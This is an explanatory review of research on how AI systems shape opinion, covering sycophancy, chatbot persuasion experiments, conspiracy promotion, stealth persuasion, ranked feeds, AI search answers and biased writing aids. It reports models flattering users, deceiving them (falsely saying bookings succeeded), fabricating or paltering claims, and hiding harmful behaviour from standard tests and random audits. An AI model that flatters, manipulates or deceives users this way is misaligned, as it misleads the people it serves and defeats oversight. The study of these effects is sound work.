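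This model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. An auditor who sampled conversations at random would also see mostly good advice. One attempted fix, adding ordinary safety examples, barely reduced the harmful behaviour even when they made up 75% of the training data, although it improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the assistant stopped lying that bookings had succeeded but began talking users out of their trips, which is harder to spot.

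The behaviour appeared when the researchers optimised over only one or two exchanges, so it didn't depend on long-range planning. The main weakness is that no real people took part, so Williams and colleagues show that such training can produce targeting if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do. Training models explicitly to persuade has similar side effects. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), rewarding models only for changing a listener's belief made them fabricate claims more than four times as often.

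### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder case occurred in a real product a few months after that work appeared. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

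The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its account includes no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

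OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard tests were generally good, and in a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". OpenAI had also used user approval to train the model, so approval in the trial was unlikely to reveal a problem caused by that training.

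OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That change should help with flattery that users soon tire of, but it wouldn't remove the incentive in the two-step example, where the long-term score is higher because the user has changed.

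### Sycophancy in 2026

Developers have since reported progress. In the system card for GPT-5, the document describing the model and its tests, OpenAI reported significant advances in minimising sycophancy. In June 2026 Anthropic said its Claude Sonnet 5 model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones, so efforts to reduce flattery can evidently go too far.

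An outside comparison found no such improvement across the industry. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 102 models from 17 companies about 30 decisions, such as how to divide or invest money. They asked about each decision twice, first as a user leaning one way and then as a user leaning the other, so a model that considered only the merits would make much the same case both times. Every model, on average, gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The researchers found no significant trend in this tendency among models released since 2024.

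These findings can both be true, because "sycophancy" covers several behaviours. A model may stop endorsing false statements and still choose its arguments to suit the user. Measurements of a single behaviour can also mislead. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which just asking "are you sure?" changed the answers of ten models 46% of the time on average. Some of those changes may have corrected a mistake, so the figure doesn't measure deference alone. The paper also notes that scores shift substantially when a user's view is phrased as a question rather than an assertion, and that researchers often use automated judges to score sycophancy without checking them against human perception.

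It is also unclear how strongly users' tastes push companies towards flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann gave some participants a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic than usual. Those participants found it slightly less useful than the ordinary one and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a difference that was only marginally significant. The ordinary chatbot already flattered people, so this suggests that demand for flattery has a limit, not that people dislike it. OpenAI's trial users, by contrast, had seemed to like a sycophantic version of GPT-4o that the company withdrew within days of releasing it.

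## How far can an AI change a person's mind in conversation?

Sycophancy tends to leave people's beliefs unchanged. But a company or campaign can instruct a chatbot to argue against those beliefs, and researchers have tested how well this works on tens of thousands of people.

In most of the experiments, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat by text with a model that argues for one side, and then rate the statement again. A randomly chosen control group has no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the gap between the two groups' average final ratings, in points. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 or that one person in five moved by 50. It doesn't mean that 10% of people would change their vote.

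### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In the largest set of experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 UK adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after two exchanges without losing pay. The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers varied several features of the chatbots to see which ones mattered:

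| Change to the chatbot | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Persuasion training, on open models | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, on commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
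| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

For persuasion training, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. Building a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't require a large company's resources.

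Personalisation added less than one point by every method, which was less than many people had feared. But the models knew only a participant's opinion, the reasons they gave for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. An assistant with months of someone's conversations has far more information to use. The evidence is also mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier work in which messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

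Researchers also disagree about whether conversation persuades people more than a written message does. In the UK experiments, chatting with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They studied controversial issues in the United States, and the different setting may explain part of the disagreement.

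Of the eight strategies Hackenburg and colleagues tried, supplying facts worked best. Two techniques that human campaigners value did worse than a plain instruction to persuade. One was moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and the other was deep canvassing, which draws people into talking about their experiences. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims, so something else about a fact-heavy style could account for part of this association.

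### Why the persuasive settings were less accurate

An automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, and its scores agreed well with professional fact-checkers' scores. Accuracy fell in many of the settings that made models more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, its checkable claims per conversation rose from fewer than 10 to more than 25, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

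The evidence suggests that the number of claims, rather than their falsehood, makes a model more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They also instructed one large model to fabricate information, and it persuaded people no better than before. That test is weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A more likely reason the persuasive conditions were less accurate is that a model pushed to produce many facts soon runs out of accurate ones.

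The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. Such a chatbot would shift people's views by about 16 points, or 26 points if they had disagreed at the start, and almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

### Voters in three countries

Voters' minds are harder to change about candidates than about policies, because most voters already have opinions about the candidates. Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president in 2024. Support for the favoured candidate rose by around 2–3 points out of 100 (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). About six minutes with the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). David Rand, one of the researchers,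 told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

The same team repeated the experiment with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland before their 2025 elections. The chatbots shifted ratings there by about ten points on average, Brewminate reports. Effects also reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the chatbots discussed a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Americans had heard about Trump and Harris for years, so they probably had less to learn about them than about psychedelics. This doesn't explain the Canadian and Polish results as easily.

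The models were more persuasive when they argued about a candidate's policies than about personality. They had instructions to stick to facts, but in all three countries the models supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion can exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge.

### Against human persuaders

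A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people who persuade for a living or for sport. Participants in the UK weren't told whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points, more than any group of people did:

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
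|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

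The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The chat software also put people at a disadvantage by blocking copy and paste, so a campaigner with prepared answers might come closer to matching the AI. A friend or family doctor might too, since everyone in these experiments was talking to a stranger.

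The AI also did better than human canvassers at getting people to donate money. Participants chatted with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI increased the average donation by 21p and the canvassers increased it by 7p.

Most of this persuasion wears off. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin's team found that about a third did. In the 2026 follow-up, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a second donation decision after four and a half months.

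### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Political issues usually have true arguments on both sides. Conspiracy theories mostly don't, which makes them a better test of whether accuracy gives a persuader an advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued either for the theory or against it. In the first three experiments the model was GPT-4o:

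| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the accuracy instruction, the model was about as good at spreading the theories as at debunking them, and the standard safeguards made little difference. But debunking produced more very large changes. With safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

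A one-sentence instruction to be accurate made the model roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and about as effective as before at debunking them. The model failed to promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often ended up arguing against it as it gathered true facts. When it did promote the theory, it was still 64% as effective as the standard version. It did so by paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, so fact-checking each claim wouldn't catch it. For example, a model can truthfully mention that governments have run secret experiments and leave the listener to connect them with the white trails behind aircraft.

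This seems to conflict with the finding that fabrication added nothing to political persuasion. The different subjects probably explain the different results. A model can find plenty of true evidence for either side of an argument about rail fares, but it soon has to invent evidence to argue that the moon landing was faked.

In a fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer commercial models explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points, and between 41% and 89% of their claims were false. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it had been told to promote, so belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions.

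Corrections worked well. Researchers told people who had heard arguments for a theory that the model had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims one by one. After the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the chat. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the chat, then fell to 10% after the correction. But conditions were ideal. The correction arrived within minutes, addressed the exact claims the person had just read and came with an admission of deceit. Someone misled outside an experiment is unlikely to get any of these advantages.

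After a debunking conversation, the share of people who said they would publicly post in favour of their theory also fell, by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that share by 9 points at most, and none of the increases was statistically significant. The study used hypothetical posts for ethical reasons, so these figures measure only what people said they would share.

### Whether users can protect themselves

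Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many inaccurate claims a persuader made and whether people felt it had lied or made things up. In Costello's first experiment, participants rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger and gained more trust in AI when the chatbot promoted a conspiracy theory than when it debunked one.

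A conversational style can make a chatbot's false claims seem more credible. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried what they thought was a new health assistant. It gave them false answers, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

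Some participants could also click a button to verify the answers. Trust fell only among those who clicked, and a small warning icon made no difference on its own. Nearly half clicked when it was optional. People who choose to click may already be more sceptical, so offering an optional button probably has a smaller effect than the gap in trust between clickers and everyone else. Another version required users to click before continuing, which avoids this self-selection but would soon irritate frequent users.

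Labeling messages as AI-written may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

### Why manipulation often added little

The experiments above measure persuasion of every kind, including honest argument. Akbulut and colleagues tried to isolate manipulation by counting eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and food supplements. A third of the participants read information cards, and the others chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as moving them towards a riskier fund. The model was instructed to use manipulative tactics with half of the people it chatted with and not to deceive the rest.

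In the policy conversations, an automated judge found at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of the model's replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they hadn't. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed policy opinions, and both changed them more than the cards did.

Part of the explanation is that the version without manipulative instructions had the same persuasive goal. It could still use ordinary arguments, and these may have produced most of the effect in both groups. The tactics also seem to have opposite effects. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often when the model disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on the person's surroundings, such as the information available to them. These are correlations, and a model may well turn to fear or guilt once someone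 has started to resist. None of the tactics was significantly associated with what people did afterwards, such as giving money.

In some cases, the manipulative version did work better than the ordinary one, as in strengthening people's existing leanings about investments and reversing their choice of supplement. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the ordinary version was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. The health cards quoted supposed reviews from other users, which may have been unusually convincing. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so testing a model only on British voters reveals little about how it would affect Indian investors.

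For a developer, this means that counting manipulative phrases can't stand in for measuring their effects.

### From paid experiments to ordinary use

Almost all of these participants were paid to discuss a subject that someone else had chosen. Outside an experiment, they could close the window, change the subject or hear the opposing case an hour later. The average effect on a whole population is roughly the share of people who have the conversation multiplied by how far it moves them. If a conversation moves people 10 points but only 3% of voters have it, average opinion shifts by 0.3 points, before accounting for fading or counter-arguments.

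Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this more directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant with features similar to ChatGPT's and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After a month of ordinary use, some participants received a version with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. After eight more weeks, a separate group who had used the ordinary assistant had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

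The secret campaign shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, those effects equal shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

The main obstacle was finding a chance to bring up basic income, which the assistant mentioned in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of those participants had seen a mention, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Even then, 40% never saw one. Infrequent mentions don't fully explain the small effect, because the estimate was only 0.068 even among people the secret arguments did reach. The relevant sentences came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212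 in the open one.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, while the effects of many of the secret arguments had weeks to fade. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as those of the UK conversations, it would be about 0.14 after a month, still four times the effect of the secret campaign.

Velez and colleagues argue that a company that tried this could lose users who noticed. Participants with the secret version found the assistant slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it, but the differences were only about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. They also used and trusted the assistant about as much as the other participants did, so the risk of losing users is a weak deterrent.

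The experiment could understate the danger because the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, while a company could also train a model to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. But in other ways persuasion was easier than usual, because few Americans have firm opinions about basic income and the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. The researchers expect smaller effects on a divisive issue or in a prominent election.

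Conversations about elections are also rare, at least on one service. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, during the US midterm campaign, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. Only about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. These are shares of conversations rather than people. At the 0.51% rate, someone who starts 200 conversations over a few months would discuss the election once on average.

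A campaign can text voters before they raise the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. Such use is weak evidence of how many votes the conversations change. A campaign could measure the effect by choosing at random which voters to text and later surveying everyone, including those who never replied. Rival campaigns can use the same models, and their messages may partly cancel out. Even so, the 1-point shift that Velez and colleagues estimated could decide a close election.

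## What do AI-ranked feeds, AI search answers and writing aids do to opinion?

Feeds, AI search answers and writing aids influence people through what they select and how they word it, so unlike a chatbot instructed to promote a policy, they don't need a chance to bring it up. A feed might show more posts about crime, for example, and a writing aid might finish someone's sentence about fracking with an argument for it.

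Researchers have tested feeds mostly in the United States, and mostly for their effect on affective polarisation. This is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party's supporters and how warmly they feel towards the other party's. Participants usually rate each group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). These are the main experiments:

| Platform and change to the feed | People | Length | Effect on attitudes |
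|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020: newest posts first | About 23,000 and 21,000 | 3 months | None detected |
| Facebook, 2020: a third less content from like-minded sources | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
| X, 2023: ranking turned on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions |
| X, 2023: ranking turned off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| X, 2024: hostile political posts moved down | 727 | 1 week | 2.1 points warmer towards the other party |
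| X, 2024: hostile political posts added | 529 | 1 week | 2.5 points cooler towards the other party |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25: five alternative rankings | 9,386 | 6 months | Affective polarisation 0.027 standard deviations lower |

### Turning a ranked feed off

Before the 2020 election, Meta agreed to let outside academics help design experiments on consenting users. Andrew Guess of Princeton and colleagues gave some of these users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual ranking. People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

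On Facebook, the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds and uncivil content fell by almost half, as Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Yet the researchers detected no effect on affective polarisation, views on issues, political knowledge or turnout.

Two companion experiments had similar results. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, showed people less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and found no measurable effect on eight measures of attitude. Guess's team also removed all reshared posts from some Facebook feeds. This had no measurable effect on attitudes either, but people knew less about the news, because more of the reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

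Guess's team found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one, and concluded that ranking might not be the root cause of problems such as polarisation. But Meta had altered the ranked feed, which the control group saw, partway through the study. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) counted 63 temporary emergency changes around the election that Guess's team hadn't reported, meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Using other Facebook data, Bagchi's team estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% during the period of the changes. A good part of the ranked feed's apparent advantage may therefore have come from measures that Meta later withdrew.

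The estimate is rough because its dates don't line up exactly with the experiment's and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. The criticism also applies more to the findings on what people saw than to those on what they thought. Participants answered the attitude surveys on average about six weeks into the experiment, within days of the election, so many had probably spent most of that time with the earlier version of the feed. This is hard to confirm because the dates of most of the changes aren't public.

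Accounts also differ on how open Meta was. Courthouse News reported that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said the company had announced the changes publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

### Turning it on

Nearly everyone in the Facebook experiment had used a ranked feed for years before the researchers took it away. X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could test the effects of both turning the ranked feed on and turning it off. They paid people to use one of the two feeds, chosen at random, without X's cooperation.

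Turning ranking off had no detectable effect on attitudes, as on Facebook, but turning it on changed some of them. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable than those who stayed, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party allegiance and affective polarisation didn't change.

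The accounts people followed help explain why the effect ran only one way. Compared with the chronological feed, X's ranked feed showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. It also favoured conservative posts. People new to the ranked feed started following conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they turned ranking off, because a chronological feed shows posts from whomever the user follows. Conservative accounts would supply 60% more of the posts in these people's chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched.

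This is a plausible explanation of the null result on Facebook, although nobody has tested it there. Another possibility is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to ranking. Only about a quarter of the participants had been using that feed, and they had chosen it. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality. The shift also seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected. A platform that promoted both sides equally might move people in both directions and show no average effect.

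### Reranking as a safeguard

A chronological feed removes the ranking but keeps any hostile posts that a user's contacts write. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) instead varied people's exposure to hostile posts. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their X feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. The extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes. It then moved hostile posts far down the feed or, in a parallel experiment, added more of them.

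The extension made people 2.1 points warmer towards the other party by moving down an average of 85 posts a day, but it made them 2.5 points cooler by adding only 11 posts a day. Since 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, a platform's owner could presumably use the same method to inflame opinion without users realising.

The plausible range for the warming effect is wide, from 0.2 to 4.1 points. The researchers also recruited only people whose feeds contained a fair amount of politics, and took their final measurement the day after the trial. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling but showed no significant difference by then. The change in feelings about the other party could also have faded soon afterwards.

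*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such effects last if the reranking continues. It compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own for six months. The pooled effect was small but statistically significant, and two rankings had significant effects individually. One promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. The other added stories from 95 credible news sources with varied politics. Each lowered affective polarisation by a little over 0.04 standard deviations.

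On the 100-point scale, the average gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement. The researchers found no significant effect on support for partisan violence or on news knowledge, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

This change had little effect on how long participants used each platform. They spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X, and nobody knows why X was different. A platform could apply the change to everyone and leave it in place. One-off exercises, such as a structured conversation with an opponent, narrow the gap by more than five points on average, but researchers doubt that those effects last.

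The harder problem is who decides which posts are hostile. A post calling an official corrupt could be partisan abuse or accurate reporting, and a ranking that demotes it will protect some politicians from deserved criticism. Giving users the choice avoids part of this problem. Some members of Stray's team are building open-source ranking tools that would let people on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, pick or create their own feeds, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. That respects people's autonomy, but those who most enjoy hostile posts are probably the least likely to choose a calmer feed.

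### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from treating "no significant effect" as "no effect". Guess and colleagues designed their experiment to detect changes in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations or more. The average effect in Stray's experiment was 0.027, so an effect of that size on Facebook in 2020 could easily have gone undetected.

The experiments also changed different things and measured different outcomes. Gauthier's experiment shifted views on a recent prosecution and a foreign leader. Such views are less settled than feelings about the parties, which build up over decades. Similarly, in conversations with chatbots, people changed their minds more about unfamiliar subjects than about Trump and Harris.

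Short trials can overstate or understate a feed's effects. A week is long enough to detect a reaction to angry posts but too short to show whether it lasts. Three months may be too short to undo the effects of a feed someone has used for ten years. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the 2020 project, gave the trial's length as one possible reason for their null results, and people's other sources of information as another (UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023)).

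### AI search answers

An AI search answer replaces a list of sources with a single account of what they say. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested such accounts. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to news questions in 14 languages.

The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI answers they evaluated. The most common problem was poor sourcing, such as attributing a claim to a broadcaster that hadn't made it, which affected 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated facts, appeared in 20%, and some answers had both problems. Gemini raised the sourcing average considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants.

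Broadcasters compete with these assistants for audiences, so they have an interest in the result. They also counted a missing attribution as a problem even when the answer was correct, so the 20% figure is a better guide than the 45% to how often a reader would have been misinformed. The figures are more than a year old, and results had been improving. On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one, ASIS International reported.

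Errors matter less if readers open the sources and notice the mistakes. The Pew figures on Google searches suggested that AI summaries make readers less likely to open sources, but they couldn't establish cause. Agarwal and Sen (2026) have since tested for a causal effect in an experiment. They recruited about a thousand people in January 2026 and tracked their searches for two weeks, using a browser extension to hide Google's AI Overviews from a randomly chosen group.

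The two economists wrote in ProMarket that the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8%. If 100 searches without summaries led to 50 clicks, the same searches with summaries would lead to about 30. Searches that ended without a click rose by 34.5%. Clicks on advertisements didn't change, so the loss fell on the websites that supply the information, and Google has little immediate financial reason to reverse it.

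Together, the two studies suggest that a mistake in a summary will often reach people who never see the source that would correct it. Their results can't simply be combined, though, because one study tested assistants on news questions and the other covered Google searches of every kind. Fewer clicks also aren't always a harm, since someone who wants to know when the sun sets doesn't need to open a web page.

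Neither study measured opinions. The closest evidence is about ordinary search results. In 2015, the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five experiments in which 4,556 undecided voters researched candidates on a mock search engine. Giving a higher rank to pages that favoured one candidate could shift voting preferences by 20% or more. But in four of the experiments, Americans were reading about an Australian election and knew almost nothing about the candidates. An AI search summary could have a stronger effect than a ranking because it gives readers a conclusion, or a weaker effect because many readers only glance at it.

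### Writing aids

A writing aid presents an opinion as a possible end to the user's own sentence. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested the effect of such suggestions in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, while others received suggestions from a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, that the researchers had set up to favour one side.

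Five hundred other people then judged the opinions in the posts, so the researchers did not have to rely on the writers' own account of what they meant. Posts written with the assistant leaned towards its side, and so did the writers' answers to a survey afterwards. Writers could have accepted suggestions in their posts just to save time, but the survey offered no suggestions.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. They ran two experiments with 2,582 people to test biased autocomplete on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. Writers' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most writers didn't notice that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them.

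The researchers also showed some participants similar suggestions as plain text. This had less effect than autocomplete, so the influence can't come only from the information in the suggestions. Autocomplete may have more effect because people take what they have written as evidence of what they believe. Psychologists have long found that people who write an essay for a position tend to move towards it, at least if they feel they chose to write it.

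Williams-Ceci's team warned some people about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in opinion. This is worse than the result for the health chatbot, where people who used a verification button at least trusted its false answers less. A label on a writing aid is therefore a poor substitute for checking its suggestions for bias before release.

It is less clear how much this matters outside the laboratory. The researchers made their assistants biased on purpose and measured attitudes soon after the writing. Most people use writing aids for emails and reports, and seldom for essays on topics such as capital punishment. Any broad effect would more likely come through readers, who don't know that a model suggested part of the text. If many writers use one model, its slant could also appear in texts that seem independent.

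### Effects that user-level experiments miss

Researchers can measure exposure and clicks accurately because software records them, and random assignment gives good estimates of how a changed feed affects one person over weeks or months. Researchers are much less certain what happens when a platform changes the feed for everyone, because an experiment's participants with a calmer feed still have friends who use the ordinary one, and politicians still write posts to suit the ordinary feed.

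The indirect effects of feed ranking, such as changes in what people post, could be larger than its direct effects on individual readers. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) found that people felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets chosen for engagement than after reading a chronological feed. According to the paper, such ranking may also encourage users to write divisive posts, which an experiment on individual readers can't measure. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would consistently make debate on a platform less segregated, even though Gauthier's experiment found no effect on individual users' polarisation. This estimate is weaker evidence than a trial because it depends on assumptions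 about how people would behave under a chronological feed.

There are also reasons not to attribute too much to feeds. Affective polarisation in the United States was rising decades before social media existed. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that political polarisation had grown fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. Television and talk radio also still carry a lot of partisan argument.

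A platform could get better evidence by changing the ranking for whole regions at once and comparing them with the rest of the country. Outside researchers can't do this with a browser extension, and even their smaller studies depend on knowing which ranking people were using at the time. Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major changes consistently, but access to data has worsened in some respects. As of 2024, Meta's last update to the data they used to examine the emergency changes was in 2022.

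## What happens when people rely on an AI for judgement or comfort?

Some people ask an AI assistant whether their partner is treating them badly, or what to write to a sister after a quarrel, and then do as it suggests. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025 for harm from this kind of reliance. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

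### When an assistant takes over someone's judgement

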